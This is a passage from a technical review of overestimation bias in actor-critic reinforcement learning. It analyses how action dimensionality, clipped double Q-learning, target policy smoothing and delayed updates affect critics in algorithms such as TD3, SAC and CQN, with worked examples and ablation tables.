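Time limits also complicate the measurement of bias. When an episode ends only because it reaches the time limit, Fujimoto and colleagues still include the critic's estimate of the next state in the target, so their critic learns the value of a task that continues indefinitely. In InvertedPendulum, which gives a reward of 1 per step, a policy that never drops the pole has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. After step 950 of a 1,000-step episode, however, the remaining discounted return is only 39.5, and comparing the critic's estimate with that return makes an accurate critic appear to overestimate by about 60. Measuring the return over a new full-length episode that starts from the same state avoids this error.

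Reward size affects every comparison between tasks. If a critic's estimate is 10 too high, the error is a tenth of the discounted return in InvertedPendulum. In HalfCheetah, where TD3 earns almost 10 points per step, the same error is about a hundredth of the discounted return. In Reacher, it is larger than the score for the whole episode. The scale can also depend on the algorithm's settings within one task. Fujimoto and colleagues multiplied SAC's rewards by 3 in Walker2d and Ant, as its creators had done, which triples the reward part of the values the critic learns. A fair comparison across d would have to express the bias as a share of the returns available in each task.

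The table gives each algorithm's highest average return during training, so it doesn't show a later collapse. In Hopper, the re-tuned DDPG peaked at 1,860 but averaged 1,062 over its last ten evaluations, while TD3 fell 7% from its peak. Part of any such drop is a statistical effect. As in Q-learning, taking the maximum of noisy values favors those that are too high by chance, so the peak tends to be an overestimate.

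Recent comparisons avoid some of these problems but don't measure the critic's accuracy. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested several algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks with ten runs each and averaged the last five evaluations instead of taking the peak. SAC's normalised score was 0.904 and TD3's was 0.796. These scores don't show whether TD3 was behind because of errors in its value estimates, slower exploration or something else. Agyei and colleagues compared DDPG and TD3 on four applied control problems by how closely they followed a target, how much control effort they used and how well they coped with disturbances. These measures don't separate the possible causes either.

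In another experiment, which bears more directly on exploitation, Gao and colleagues compared an actor trained to find the action a learned evaluator rates highest with two solvers that search for that action at every step. The evaluator combines estimates from all earlier rounds of training, and the algorithm penalises moving far from the initial policy. Across Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, the actor's normalised return was 1.18, and the solvers' were 1.03 and 1.25.

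One solver did somewhat worse than the actor, with about four times the training time, and the other did slightly better, with about eight times. Both should have done clearly worse if optimising harder against the evaluator mainly uncovered its errors. The penalty, which DDPG lacks, and the fresh data in every round probably kept those errors small near the actions the evaluator rated highly.

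## What happens when the number of dimensions changes?

Comparisons between robots leave the effect of the number of action dimensions unclear. A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only the length of the action. In *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Robot Learning*, Seo and Abbeel (2024) study how critics perform when actions are long, and a later version of the paper includes such an experiment.

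### Adding action entries that do nothing

Seo and Abbeel lengthened the action by 54, 144 or 294 entries that the environment ignores. On each version of the task, they trained TD3 and the Coarse-to-fine Q-Network (CQN), which has a critic but no actor.

| Ignored entries added | TD3's return | TD3's value estimate | CQN's return | CQN's value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140.7 | 16.25 | 236.6 | 18.8 |
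| 54 | 7.18 | −17.45 | 219.5 | 20.3 |
| 144 | 0.56 | 100 million | 185.4 | 16.4 |
| 294 | 0.27 | 400 million | 202.9 | 18.7 |

With 144 or more ignored action entries, TD3's value estimates diverged while the agent earned almost no reward. This is the best evidence that more action dimensions can make a critic easier to exploit.

The row with 54 entries fits that explanation less well. TD3 lost 95% of its return, but its average value estimate was negative while its return was still positive, so the critic wasn't overestimating on average. False slopes in the critic could still have misled the actor. Or the critic may have learned less about the entries that matter, because exploration noise varies all the ignored entries at random and the critic has to learn from limited data that they are irrelevant.

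The jump from −17.45 to 100 million is also far too large for a one-step error that grows in proportion to d or its square root. It looks more like a threshold effect, which the condition for self-excitation can produce. An error grows when γk(x*, x) exceeds k(x, x), where k(x, x) and k(x*, x) measure how strongly an update at the stored pair x changes the value at x and at the next pair x*.

Suppose the critic is linear, and the state inputs and useful actions contribute 100 to both kernel values. Each ignored entry is 0.5 in the data and 1 at the actor's choice, so it contributes 0.25 to k(x, x) and 0.5 to k(x*, x). With m ignored entries and γ = 0.99, the two sides are

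γk(x*, x) = 99 + 0.495m

k(x, x) = 100 + 0.25m

The error shrinks with four ignored entries and grows with five. In the earlier one-weight example, d did not affect the condition because every input moved from 0.5 to 1. Here most of the critic's input stays the same between the stored pair and the next one, which keeps the values stable until enough entries have moved. The threshold of five comes from the invented figure of 100, and a real network's threshold could be anywhere, including below one.

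The smallest addition in the experiment was 54 entries, more than three times as many as a Humanoid action has. The results therefore can't show whether an actor with one output is safer than one with six or seventeen.

Each added entry gives the actor another output and the critic another input. One could separate these two effects by giving the critic the same number of extra inputs but filling them with random numbers instead of letting the actor set them. If the critic's values then stayed reasonable, the actor's control over the entries would be the cause of the failure. If the agent still failed, the cause would be the difficulty of learning from so many irrelevant inputs.

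### Outputting several actions at once

The main experiments in the same paper lengthen the action differently, by having the agent choose several consecutive actions at once. Robots that learn by copying human demonstrations often do better when they predict a sequence of actions, and Seo and Abbeel wanted to know whether reinforcement learning would benefit too.

Researchers first tested return prediction without an actor. They trained networks on recorded demonstrations from BiGym, a set of simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot, to predict the return from the current observation and either one action or a sequence of actions. Networks given a sequence of 50 actions had a lower error on held-out data than networks given a single action.

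The evaluator with the larger action input was more accurate. This test did not involve selecting actions for their high estimates, and the networks learned from actual returns, without bootstrapping. Seo and Abbeel suggest that a sequence often corresponds to a recognisable behaviour such as going straight, whose consequences are easier to predict than those of a single movement.

The result reversed when an actor was trained to maximise the critic's estimates. Seo and Abbeel changed SAC and TD3 so that the actor output a sequence of actions and the critic rated it, and trained them on the standing task from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid. Both algorithms severely overestimated the values despite using two critics, and neither learned to stand.

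The labels on these runs, AS2 and AS4, appear to mean sequences of two and four actions. Seo and Abbeel's other HumanoidBench experiments used the version of the robot with dexterous hands, whose actions each have 61 entries. On that robot, the actor would output 122 or 244 numbers at a time. Even 122 is about seven times the number of entries in an action for Gymnasium's Humanoid.

Seo and Abbeel's explanation for the failure is that a wider action space makes the critic more prone to approximation error, which the actor then exploits by maximising the critic's value too aggressively. The inflated values and failed training fit this explanation, but using action sequences changes more than the number of dimensions, because the later actions in a sequence also relate differently to the reward.

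In Seo and Abbeel's method, the agent computes a new action sequence at every step, and the replay buffer stores the actions it carried out. If the training target counts only the next reward, changing a later action in the sequence cannot change the target, because that reward and the next state have already happened.

The later actions still carry information, because the agent chose them after seeing what happened. If the robot stumbles, for instance, its next few actions will probably be large corrections. A critic could learn that calm later actions go with high values, and the actor could then plan calm later actions without doing anything to prevent the stumble. If the SAC and TD3 runs used targets of this kind, part of the overestimation may have come from mistaking a correlation for an effect. (Targets that count three steps of reward, which Seo and Abbeel also used, would reduce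 the problem for short sequences.)

### Training without an actor

Seo and Abbeel built their method on CQN because it has no separate actor that could exploit the critic. CQN divides the range of each action entry, −1 to 1, into five intervals and selects the one with the highest value. It then divides that interval into five and selects again. After three rounds the interval is 0.016 wide, and the agent uses its midpoint. CQN compares only 15 values per entry to pick one of 125 intervals, and it doesn't follow any gradient with respect to the action.

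CQN's values stayed between 16 and 21 in the test with ignored entries, while TD3's reached 400 million. CQN has no actor, but it can still overestimate values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, as Q-learning does. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the actor caused TD3's divergence.

A more likely reason for CQN's stability is that it gives each action entry its own values and training target. Each target takes its maximum over only that entry's five intervals, whether the action has six entries or 244. In TD3, a single value depends on all the entries, so the actor can add up a small false gain from each. Because CQN both removes the actor and largely prevents errors from adding up across entries, the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

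The networks differ as well. CQN's networks in the HumanoidBench runs use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's internal values to a standard size. Hussing and colleagues kept SAC's values from diverging in Finger-spin by normalising the critic's features, so layer normalisation could also account for some of CQN's stability.

A critic can remain useful when actions have very many dimensions. CQN-AS, the version of CQN that chooses sequences of actions, outperformed both CQN and ordinary SAC on most of eight HumanoidBench tasks without using demonstrations. It chose four actions at a time on these tasks, which makes 244 numbers per decision. On the BiGym tasks it chose 16 actions at a time, and longer sequences tended to improve its performance.

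The BiGym result is weaker evidence about exploitation. Its agents started from human demonstrations, and an additional training objective rewarded them for imitating successful behaviour, which keeps their actions closer to the data. Their critics could also represent only returns between −2 and 2, so the values could not diverge. The HumanoidBench runs had neither of these safeguards.

CQN-AS did worse than CQN on locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the actions are torques. Seo and Abbeel suggest that a sequence of joint positions is easier to learn from than a sequence of raw torques because its meaning is clearer. CQN-AS has no actor to exploit the critic, so longer actions can lower the return without exploitation. A fall in return is therefore poor evidence of exploitation unless someone has also measured the critic's values.

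Q-chunking, which Qiyang Li, Zhiyuan Zhou and Sergey Levine introduced in 2025, keeps a policy but requires it to stay close to the behaviour in a set of recorded data. The critic rates a whole sequence of actions, and the agent carries out the whole sequence before choosing again. The training target includes the rewards from all those steps, so the later actions affect it. The method learned long manipulation tasks successfully. This suggests that a long action is dangerous mainly when the actor is free to move far from the data, although the different training target may explain part of the success.

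### A larger action representation with the same eight actions

In all these experiments the actor's output grew. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) instead enlarged only the critic's internal representation of the action. In their Ant experiments, the actor kept its eight outputs throughout.

The TD7 algorithm adds several components to TD3, including a pair of encoders, which are networks that turn their input into a longer list of features. One encoder produces a list zˢ from the state. The other produces zˢᵃ from zˢ and the action, and training adjusts both so that zˢᵃ predicts the features of the next state. The critic receives both lists and a third, φˢᵃ, which a single linear layer computes from the original state and action. Each list has 256 numbers by default, so 512 of the critic's inputs, those in zˢᵃ and φˢᵃ, depend on eight action entries.

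Ten runs on Ant with this design improved overall but had large dips in return, which coincided with jumps in the critic's value estimates. Exploitation should make the estimated value rise as the return falls, and here that happened in ordinary online training with eight action dimensions. Fujimoto and colleagues call this surprising because they associated such errors with training on a fixed dataset.

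Fujimoto and colleagues then tried reducing φˢᵃ from 256 numbers to 16 and removing zˢᵃ. These changes affected how stable the values were, even though the state features zˢ stayed the same. They conclude that φˢᵃ and zˢᵃ, which both depend on the action, were the main contributors to the error. They hypothesize that a larger action representation makes the critic more likely to extrapolate wildly to actions it hasn't seen. The size of the replay buffer, one million or 100,000 transitions, also affected how severe the problem was, as one would expect if the error depends on how well the data cover the actions.

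An invented example shows how this can happen without any new outputs for the actor. Suppose that raising a single action entry by 1 changes each of m features by either 1 or −1, and the critic's weight on every feature is wrong by 0.01 in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, and the resulting error in the critic's slope is typically about 0.01√m. That is 0.04 with 16 features and 0.16 with 256. The actor still has only one slope to follow, but the slope is four times as wrong. (As with the earlier formulas, this growth depends on the weight errors not shrinking as the number of features rises.)

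The experiment is narrower than the test with ignored entries, because it covers one robot and a specialised critic. Removing zˢᵃ also removes useful information about what the action will do, so shrinking φˢᵃ is a cleaner way to test the number of features. But the experiment does separate the number of actor outputs from the size of the critic's error, which are easy to confuse, because the error changed while the actor kept eight outputs.

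Nor did the critic need a smaller representation to become stable. Fujimoto and colleagues solved the problem by limiting the next-state value in the training target:

y = r + γ · clip(Q(s′, a′), Q_min, Q_max)

Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values the critic assigns to state-action pairs in the data. The algorithm estimates them from the batches it draws. If those values run from 20 to 80 and the critic gives the actor's next action a value of 300, the target uses 80. The actor can still move towards the overrated action, but the inflated value doesn't spread to earlier steps. When the agent tries the action, the new data can correct the critic.

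This limit stops the divergence in the earlier one-weight example, where Q = wa and the stored action has a value of 0.5w and a target of 0.99w. With the limit, the next-state value is at most 0.5w, so the target is at most 0.495w. This is below the stored action's value, so w shrinks.

Clipping prevents absurd values from spreading, but it doesn't correct overestimates that fall within the limit. If the data contain even one transition at an action of 1, the limit rises to w and the targets for all the other transitions return to 0.99w. Similarly, if the critic assigns 80 to an action whose true value is 40, clipping leaves the estimate unchanged if some other stored pair is also valued at 80.

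With clipping in place, the larger representation improved performance. Fujimoto and colleagues tested variants of TD7 on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, with ten runs for each, and TD7 performed best when the critic received all of its inputs, including zˢᵃ. A smaller representation would have avoided some of the instability but lowered returns.

### Humanoids with 61 action dimensions

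Some researchers treat overestimation in large action spaces as an established fact. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that critics are inherently prone to severe overestimation there because the actor often chooses actions far from the training data, and that clipped double Q-learning is often not enough to suppress it. The paper cites Seo and Abbeel for the claim that policies exploit these errors more in high dimensions, so it adds no independent evidence for that claim.

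The FastDSAC experiments include 25 HumanoidBench tasks with 61-dimensional actions. FastDSAC is a form of SAC whose critic predicts a normal distribution of returns instead of a single number. Training makes smaller changes to the mean where the predicted variance is large, which should limit how quickly an uncertain estimate can grow.

Xue and colleagues mainly compared FastDSAC with FastTD3, a version of TD3 for many simulations running in parallel. FastDSAC's final return was 1.8 times as high as FastTD3's on a basketball task and 3.5 times as high on a difficult balancing task. They also tested a variant of FastDSAC with the same kind of actor but a critic that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns. FastDSAC did better than this variant on all nine tasks in the comparison, and about twice as well on the balancing task.

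Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that their critic estimates values more accurately. They may be right, but these comparisons measure returns, which a critic can improve for other reasons. For example, someone must choose the range of returns the alternative critic can represent, and its performance on the basketball task was very sensitive to that choice.

More action dimensions also make exploration harder, which could lower returns even with a perfect critic. SAC adds separate noise to each action dimension. On a robot with dozens of joints, this noise can disturb the joints that need precision without producing any coordinated movement. FastDSAC learns a weight for the noise in each dimension. The weights always average 1, so raising one joint's weight lowers the average weight of the others.

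In the basketball task, the noise weights for the legs, torso and right arm fell almost to zero as the robot hit the ball. The weights for the left thumb and wrist, which hardly matter in this task, rose to about 8. A real robot design can therefore contain action entries that matter almost as little as the ignored ones in Seo and Abbeel's test. FastDSAC benefits from putting noise in these entries, but an ordinary critic could still have false slopes there. Removing the noise weights lowered returns and made the results vary more between runs, so part of the difficulty at 61 dimensions comes from exploration.

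FastTD3's results are evidence against a simple link between dimension and failure. It trains a deterministic actor on the gradient of a critic with 61 action inputs, and Xue and colleagues describe deterministic methods of this kind as the most reliable baselines for whole-body humanoid control. Seo and Abbeel's TD3, with 122 or 244 outputs, never learned to stand. But besides having fewer outputs, FastTD3 uses a critic with a fixed range of possible returns, so its estimates can't diverge, and it averages each update over 32,768 transitions.

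One detail of FastDSAC does appear to depend on d. Xue and colleagues needed layer normalisation to stabilise training on the 61-dimensional HumanoidBench tasks, but not on ten tasks from other simulators, all with fewer than 30 action dimensions. However, the training schedules also differed. The HumanoidBench runs used 128 parallel simulations and two updates per step, or 64 new transitions per update. The other runs used 1,024 or 4,096 simulations and two or four updates per step, or 512 to 2,048 new transitions per update. The critics with fewer action inputs therefore received 8 to 32 times as much new data per update to correct their errors, which alone might explain why they were stable without normalisation.

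## How do clipped double Q-learning and target policy smoothing limit the exploitation?

TD3's actor follows a critic's gradient, as DDPG's does, so it can still move towards overrated actions. TD3 mainly changes the training target. If the actor's choice of action adds an overestimate of b at every next state, the bias at the stored actions converges to 99b when γ = 0.99. Clipped double Q-learning and target policy smoothing reduce how much of b enters the target, so less of it spreads to earlier steps.

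### Taking the value from a different network

One way to reduce overestimation in Q-learning is to choose the next action with one set of estimates and take its value from another. In Double DQN, by van Hasselt and colleagues, the current network chooses the action and its target copy supplies the value. Fujimoto and colleagues tried the equivalent with an actor:

y = r + γQ′(s′, π(s′))

This target differs from DDPG's only in using the current actor π instead of its copy π′. During a million training steps, the critic overestimated about as much as DDPG's. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are too similar to give independent estimates.

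In Q-learning, a small change in the value estimates can immediately switch the preferred action, but an actor changes its action through many small steps. At τ = 0.005, the target critic is a running average of past critic weights, with an average age of about 200 updates, so it shares much of the critic's training. If an error in the critic's slope with respect to the action lasts long enough to move the actor, it will usually have reached the target critic too.

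In the quadratic example with one action dimension, the actor moves to g/2, where g is the current critic's slope error, and that critic's error there is g²/2. Suppose the current critic's slope error is 0.4 and the copy's is 0.38. The actor then moves to 0.2, where the copy's error is 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.076, only slightly smaller than the current critic's 0.08.

Double Q-learning, an older method, trains two separate sets of estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues adapted it by training two actors and two critics. Each actor climbs its own critic, but the value in the target comes from the other one:

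y₁ = r + γQ₂′(s′, π₁(s′))

y₂ = r + γQ₁′(s′, π₂(s′))

If critic 1 overestimates an action's value and actor 1 shifts toward that action, the target y₁ stays accurate as long as critic 2 doesn't overestimate it too. This version overestimated less than DDPG but did not remove the bias. The critics learn from the same replay buffer, and each one's targets contain the other's estimates, so their errors are related. Critic 2 can also overestimate the action more than critic 1 does, in which case the target uses the worse estimate.

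### The smaller of two estimates

Clipped double Q-learning uses critic 2's estimate only when it is lower than critic 1's:

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′))

To save computation, TD3 has only one actor, which climbs critic 1, and trains both critics towards the same target.

In the invented example from the beginning, the actor had climbed to an action with a true value of 40, which its critic rated at 60. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the correct target for the previous step is 40.6. The methods give different targets depending on critic 2's estimate:

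| Critic 2's estimate | Target with critic 1 alone | Double Q-learning | Clipped double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60.4 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| 70 | 60.4 | 70.3 | 60.4 |

The clipped target is never higher than the target from critic 1 alone, although it can still be too high. It can also be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this less harmful because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread the error.

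Taking the minimum also favours states where the critics agree. If both estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the smaller one is on average 0.56σ√(1 − ρ) below their common mean. With σ = 10, taking the minimum lowers the value by an average of 5.6 if the errors are independent, but by only 1.8 if their correlation is 0.9.

Critics should disagree most about actions that are rare in the data, where extrapolation error is a particular danger. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, using SAC with ten critics and a fixed HalfCheetah dataset. Throughout training, the minimum of the critics' estimates was further below their average for random actions than for actions from the policy that collected the data.

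Fujimoto and colleagues proved that clipped double Q-learning finds the optimal values if the critics are tables and every state-action pair receives unlimited updates. Each update moves the two tables' entries for a state-action pair towards the same target, which multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. Once the tables agree, taking the minimum of their values has no effect. Neural critics start from different random weights and learn from limited data, so they can keep disagreeing, and the second critic helps only where they do.

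### Two critics in the quadratic example

A second critic can be added to the quadratic example. The numbers are again an illustration and not measurements. The true value of an action with d entries is −|a|², the negative sum of their squares, and the two critics add linear errors:

Q₁(a) = −|a|² + g₁·a

Q₂(a) = −|a|² + g₂·a

The actor maximizes critic 1's value estimate and stops at a = g₁/2, where critic 1's error is |g₁|²/2 and critic 2's is g₁·g₂/2. Suppose every slope is 0.4 or −0.4, with independent random signs.

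With one dimension, the two slopes have the same sign half the time. Both critics then overestimate by 0.08, and taking the minimum doesn't reduce the error. The other half of the time, critic 2's error is −0.08, and the target uses its lower estimate. The error in the target averages zero, but its magnitude at any one state is still 0.08.

With many dimensions, the products in g₁·g₂ partly cancel, while all the terms in |g₁|² are positive:

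| Action dimensions | Critic 1's error | Typical size of critic 2's error | Chance that the minimum removes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.6% |
| 17 | 1.36 | 0.33 | under 0.001% |

In a small action space, the actor has fewer false slopes in the critic's value estimate to follow, but there are also fewer directions in which the two critics can differ. In this example, adding a second critic therefore removes error less reliably at d = 1 than at d = 17, although the error is much smaller at d = 1.

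Because all the slopes have the same size here, critic 2's error is never larger than critic 1's, and clipping gives the same result as double Q-learning. If the slopes follow a normal distribution with mean zero, critic 2's error is larger in a quarter of cases at d = 1. In those cases, clipping keeps critic 1's estimate, and the average error in the target falls below zero by about 7% of the original overestimate.

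The second critic does not change the actor's action in this example, so the actor still moves to g₁/2 and loses |g₁|²/4 of true value. The second critic helps later, when the critics learn from targets that give this action a lower value. Without it, the one-step error of 0.08 at d = 1 settles at a bias of 7.92. If the target errors average zero, the settled bias is also zero, so states that lead to overrated actions are overestimated less.

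### Critics that make the same mistakes

The results above assume that the two critics' slopes are independent. If corresponding slopes have a correlation of ρ, the average error in the clipped target is ρ|g₁|²/2. At ρ = 0.8, taking the minimum leaves 80% of the original overestimate on average, whatever the number of dimensions. The settled bias at d = 1 falls only from 7.92 to 6.34. The advantage of many dimensions largely disappears because only the independent parts of the errors cancel.

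Taking the minimum of the two critics would not remove a spike that both have in the same place, so *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) overstates the effect when it describes the minimum as removing all random spikes in the critic's surface.

An and colleagues tested how much shared slopes matter by training SAC with different numbers of critics on fixed datasets. On one Hopper dataset from a mediocre policy, SAC scored 0.8 with two critics and 100.3 with 500, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Performance was worse when the critics' gradients with respect to the action were more closely aligned.

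They then penalised the critics for having similar gradients. With this penalty, the method needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper datasets, where the unmodified version had needed 200 to 500. This is good evidence that similar gradients make taking the minimum less effective, even with only three action dimensions. It doesn't mean that ordinary TD3 needs hundreds of critics, because an agent that collects its own data can correct some shared errors by trying the overrated actions.

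*Decorrelated Double Q-learning* (Chen, 2020) does something similar in online training. The method penalises similarity between the critics' last hidden layers and also adds a correction to the value estimate. Its average peak return over five runs was higher than TD3's on Ant (5,265 versus 4,373) but lower on Walker2d (4,129 versus 4,583). These results are weak evidence about the effect of correlation between the critics, because the method makes two changes at once. Several of the TD3 scores also match or nearly match those published by Fujimoto and colleagues, so Chen may not have run the two algorithms side by side.

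Training the critics towards a shared target can also raise some value estimates, even when the target is designed to lower them. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analysed groups of critics whose shared target is the mean of their estimates minus the standard deviation. An update at one state-action pair also changes the values at others, sometimes in the opposite direction, so lowering one estimate can raise another.

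In 221 of 1,000 simulations with linear critics, the penalty acted as a bonus. In the analysis, this could not happen when each critic had its own target. The simulations used a fixed policy, fixed data and 30 action dimensions, so they don't show how often TD3 has this problem.

### When the actor climbs the minimum

Kuznetsov and colleagues note that SAC uses the smaller estimate both in the critic's target and in the objective that the actor maximises. This is still standard for continuous actions, for example in the SAC baseline in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026).

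In the one-dimensional quadratic example, an actor that maximizes the smaller of the two critic values cannot exploit slopes of opposite sign. A step from zero in either direction lowers one of the two values, so the actor stays at zero, the best action. If the slopes are identical, it moves to g/2 as before.

With two action dimensions, the actor can exploit errors that the critics share even when they disagree about other entries. Let g₁ = (0.4, 0.4) and g₂ = (0.4, −0.4). TD3's actor moves to (0.2, 0.2), where critic 2's error is zero, so the target is correct. An actor that maximizes the minimum of the two critics moves to (0.2, 0), because both critics overrate the first entry. Both critics and the target overestimate the value there by 0.08, but this actor loses only 0.04 of true value, half as much as TD3's.

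The averages over all combinations of signs follow the same pattern for every d:

| Method | Average error in the target | True value lost by the actor |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.08d | 0.04d |
| Two critics, actor climbs critic 1 (TD3) | 0 | 0.04d |
| Two critics, actor climbs the minimum (SAC) | 0.04d | 0.02d |

SAC's actor chooses a better action here, but its target is more biased because both critics influence the choice. In TD3, critic 2 doesn't directly influence the action it evaluates. The example leaves out SAC's entropy bonus and random actions, so it can't show which algorithm does better in practice.

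According to *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023), taking the minimum reduces overestimation in both algorithms but does not fully solve it.

### Adding noise to the target action

The actor can also exploit a narrow peak in the critic. Target policy smoothing reduces the peak's effect by evaluating actions around the actor's choice. For each entry of the next action, TD3 draws a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. It limits ε to between −0.5 and 0.5, which affects about 1% of draws, and adds it to the action. Finally, it limits the noisy action to the permitted range. The full target is

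y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, π′(s′) + ε), Q₂′(s′, π′(s′) + ε))

The algorithm draws new noise every time it uses a transition, so over many updates the critic learns from an average over nearby actions. Fujimoto and colleagues justify this on the grounds that similar actions should have similar values. The noise is separate from the exploration noise the agent adds when it acts.

How much smoothing helps depends on the shape of the error. Suppose the critic has a bell-shaped false peak of height h and width ℓ, so that the error at distance x from its centre is h·exp(−x²/2ℓ²). If the actor sits at the centre and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average error in the target is

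h · (ℓ²/(ℓ² + σ²))^(d/2)

This ignores the limits on the noise and on the action. With σ = 0.2, the share of the peak that reaches the target is:

| Width of the peak, ℓ | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 6 | d = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.008 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

After target policy smoothing, a peak as wide as the noise keeps 71% of its height when the action has one dimension, but only 12.5% when it has six. The noise changes each dimension separately, so the noisy action is more likely to land outside the peak when there are more dimensions. In this illustration, smoothing, like the second critic, works better when the number of action dimensions, d, is large.

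That conclusion holds only if the peak is narrow in every direction. If the false values form a ridge that depends on only one action entry, noise in the other entries has no effect. A ridge of width 0.2 keeps 71% of its height for any action dimension d.

A linear error passes through smoothing unchanged, because positive and negative noise cancel. The false slopes in the quadratic example therefore cause the same overestimate with smoothing as without it. Ball and Roberts (2021), in *OffCon³*, derive the general rule for small noise and one action dimension:

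average value ≈ Q(a) + (σ²/2) · Q″(a)

Q″ is the critic's second derivative with respect to the action, which measures how sharply the critic's value curves. At a peak, Q″ is negative, so noise lowers the average value. Noise doesn't change the average on a straight slope, where Q″ is zero.

Smoothing slightly reduces a linear error at the edge of the action range. If the actor outputs the upper limit of 1, positive noise has no effect but negative noise lowers the action, so the average action in the target becomes about 0.92. In the earlier one-weight example, where Q = wa and the stored action is 0.5, this lowers the target from 0.99w to 0.91w. That is well above the stored action's value of 0.5w, so the values still diverge. A second critic with the same weight would not prevent this. A broad error that both critics share can therefore remain almost unchanged under both remedies.

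*A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes smoothing as local averaging that reduces spiky curvature around the actor's preferred action. This averaging applies only to the target for the previous step. It doesn't directly flatten the critic at the next state, and TD3's actor still follows critic 1's gradient without added noise. The actor can therefore still move to a narrow false peak, but less of the peak's value reaches earlier steps.

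Smoothing noise also lowers real peaks in the value estimates. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) removes smoothing from its version of TD3 because nearby actions can have very different true values, and noise could hide the difference.

### SAC's random actions

Ball and Roberts point out that SAC's random actions smooth its targets in a similar way, without added noise. SAC also samples a random action when it updates the actor, so over many updates the actor follows the critic's average slope across the actions it samples, whereas TD3's actor follows the slope at a single action.

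The amount of smoothing in SAC depends on how random the policy is. A common target is an average entropy of −1 per action dimension. For a normal distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, less than half of TD3's 0.2. A false peak of width 0.2 would keep 58% of its height at d = 6, compared with 12.5% in TD3. The comparison is rough because SAC squashes its actions into the permitted range and learns a different spread for each state.

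This smoothing depends on the entropy bonus. When Ball and Roberts trained a similar algorithm without the bonus on HalfCheetah, the policy's spread quickly shrank towards zero. They describe the result as effectively DDPG, since a policy with almost no spread provides almost no smoothing.

Ball and Roberts also compared TD3 and SAC using the same network sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, with five runs per task. Final performance showed no statistically significant difference on Ant or Walker2d, while SAC did better on HalfCheetah and TD3 did better on Hopper. TD3's fixed noise and SAC's learned randomness seem about equally effective, but the comparison doesn't isolate smoothing.

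### Updating the actor less often

TD3's delayed actor updates give the critics time to reduce their errors. They also make the actor less likely to take several steps using a nearly unchanged critic, which would move it further along the same erroneous gradient.

Updating the actor less often should reduce errors further. Fujimoto and colleagues updated it once every two critic updates because they trained the critics only once per environment step, and a longer delay would have left the actor with too few updates.

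Part of the benefit may come from the target networks, because the delay also makes them change half as fast relative to the critics. In the one-weight example with τ = 0.005, the weight doubles about every 142 critic updates without the delay and about every 284 with it, so new data has twice as long to correct the critic.

### What happens without each remedy

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the three additions one at a time, removing each from TD3 and adding each to their re-tuned DDPG. They also tested the two alternatives based on Double DQN and double Q-learning, each with smoothing and delayed updates. The scores are average returns over the last ten evaluations of ten runs.

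| Version | Hopper (d = 3) | Walker2d (d = 6) | HalfCheetah (d = 6) | Ant (d = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 9,533 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the second critic | 1,837 | 2,579 | 9,793 | 850 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 2,393 | 4,034 | 8,988 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 2,407 | 4,696 | 9,591 | 3,754 |
| Re-tuned DDPG, none of the three | 1,062 | 2,362 | 8,401 | 564 |
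| DDPG with the second critic only | 1,134 | 3,979 | 6,470 | 3,819 |
| DDPG with smoothing only | 908 | 2,961 | 9,023 | 872 |
| DDPG with delayed updates only | 1,465 | 2,460 | 7,589 | 896 |
| Double Q-learning, two actors and two critics | 1,774 | 3,100 | 9,434 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN with an actor | 2,156 | 3,117 | 10,307 | 1,092 |

The second critic matters most. Removing it lowers the return by 44% on Hopper, 43% on Walker2d and 80% on Ant. On HalfCheetah the return rises by 260, or 3%, which could easily be chance. The ablation scores have no measure of spread, but TD3's peak returns on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 859 across runs.

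As with DDPG's returns, the number of action dimensions can't explain the difference between Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which both have six. The falls that end Walker2d episodes may again be part of the reason. Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates can also make the result too low, which may cancel the benefit on HalfCheetah. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that SAC agents with small actors can do better with the mean or maximum instead.

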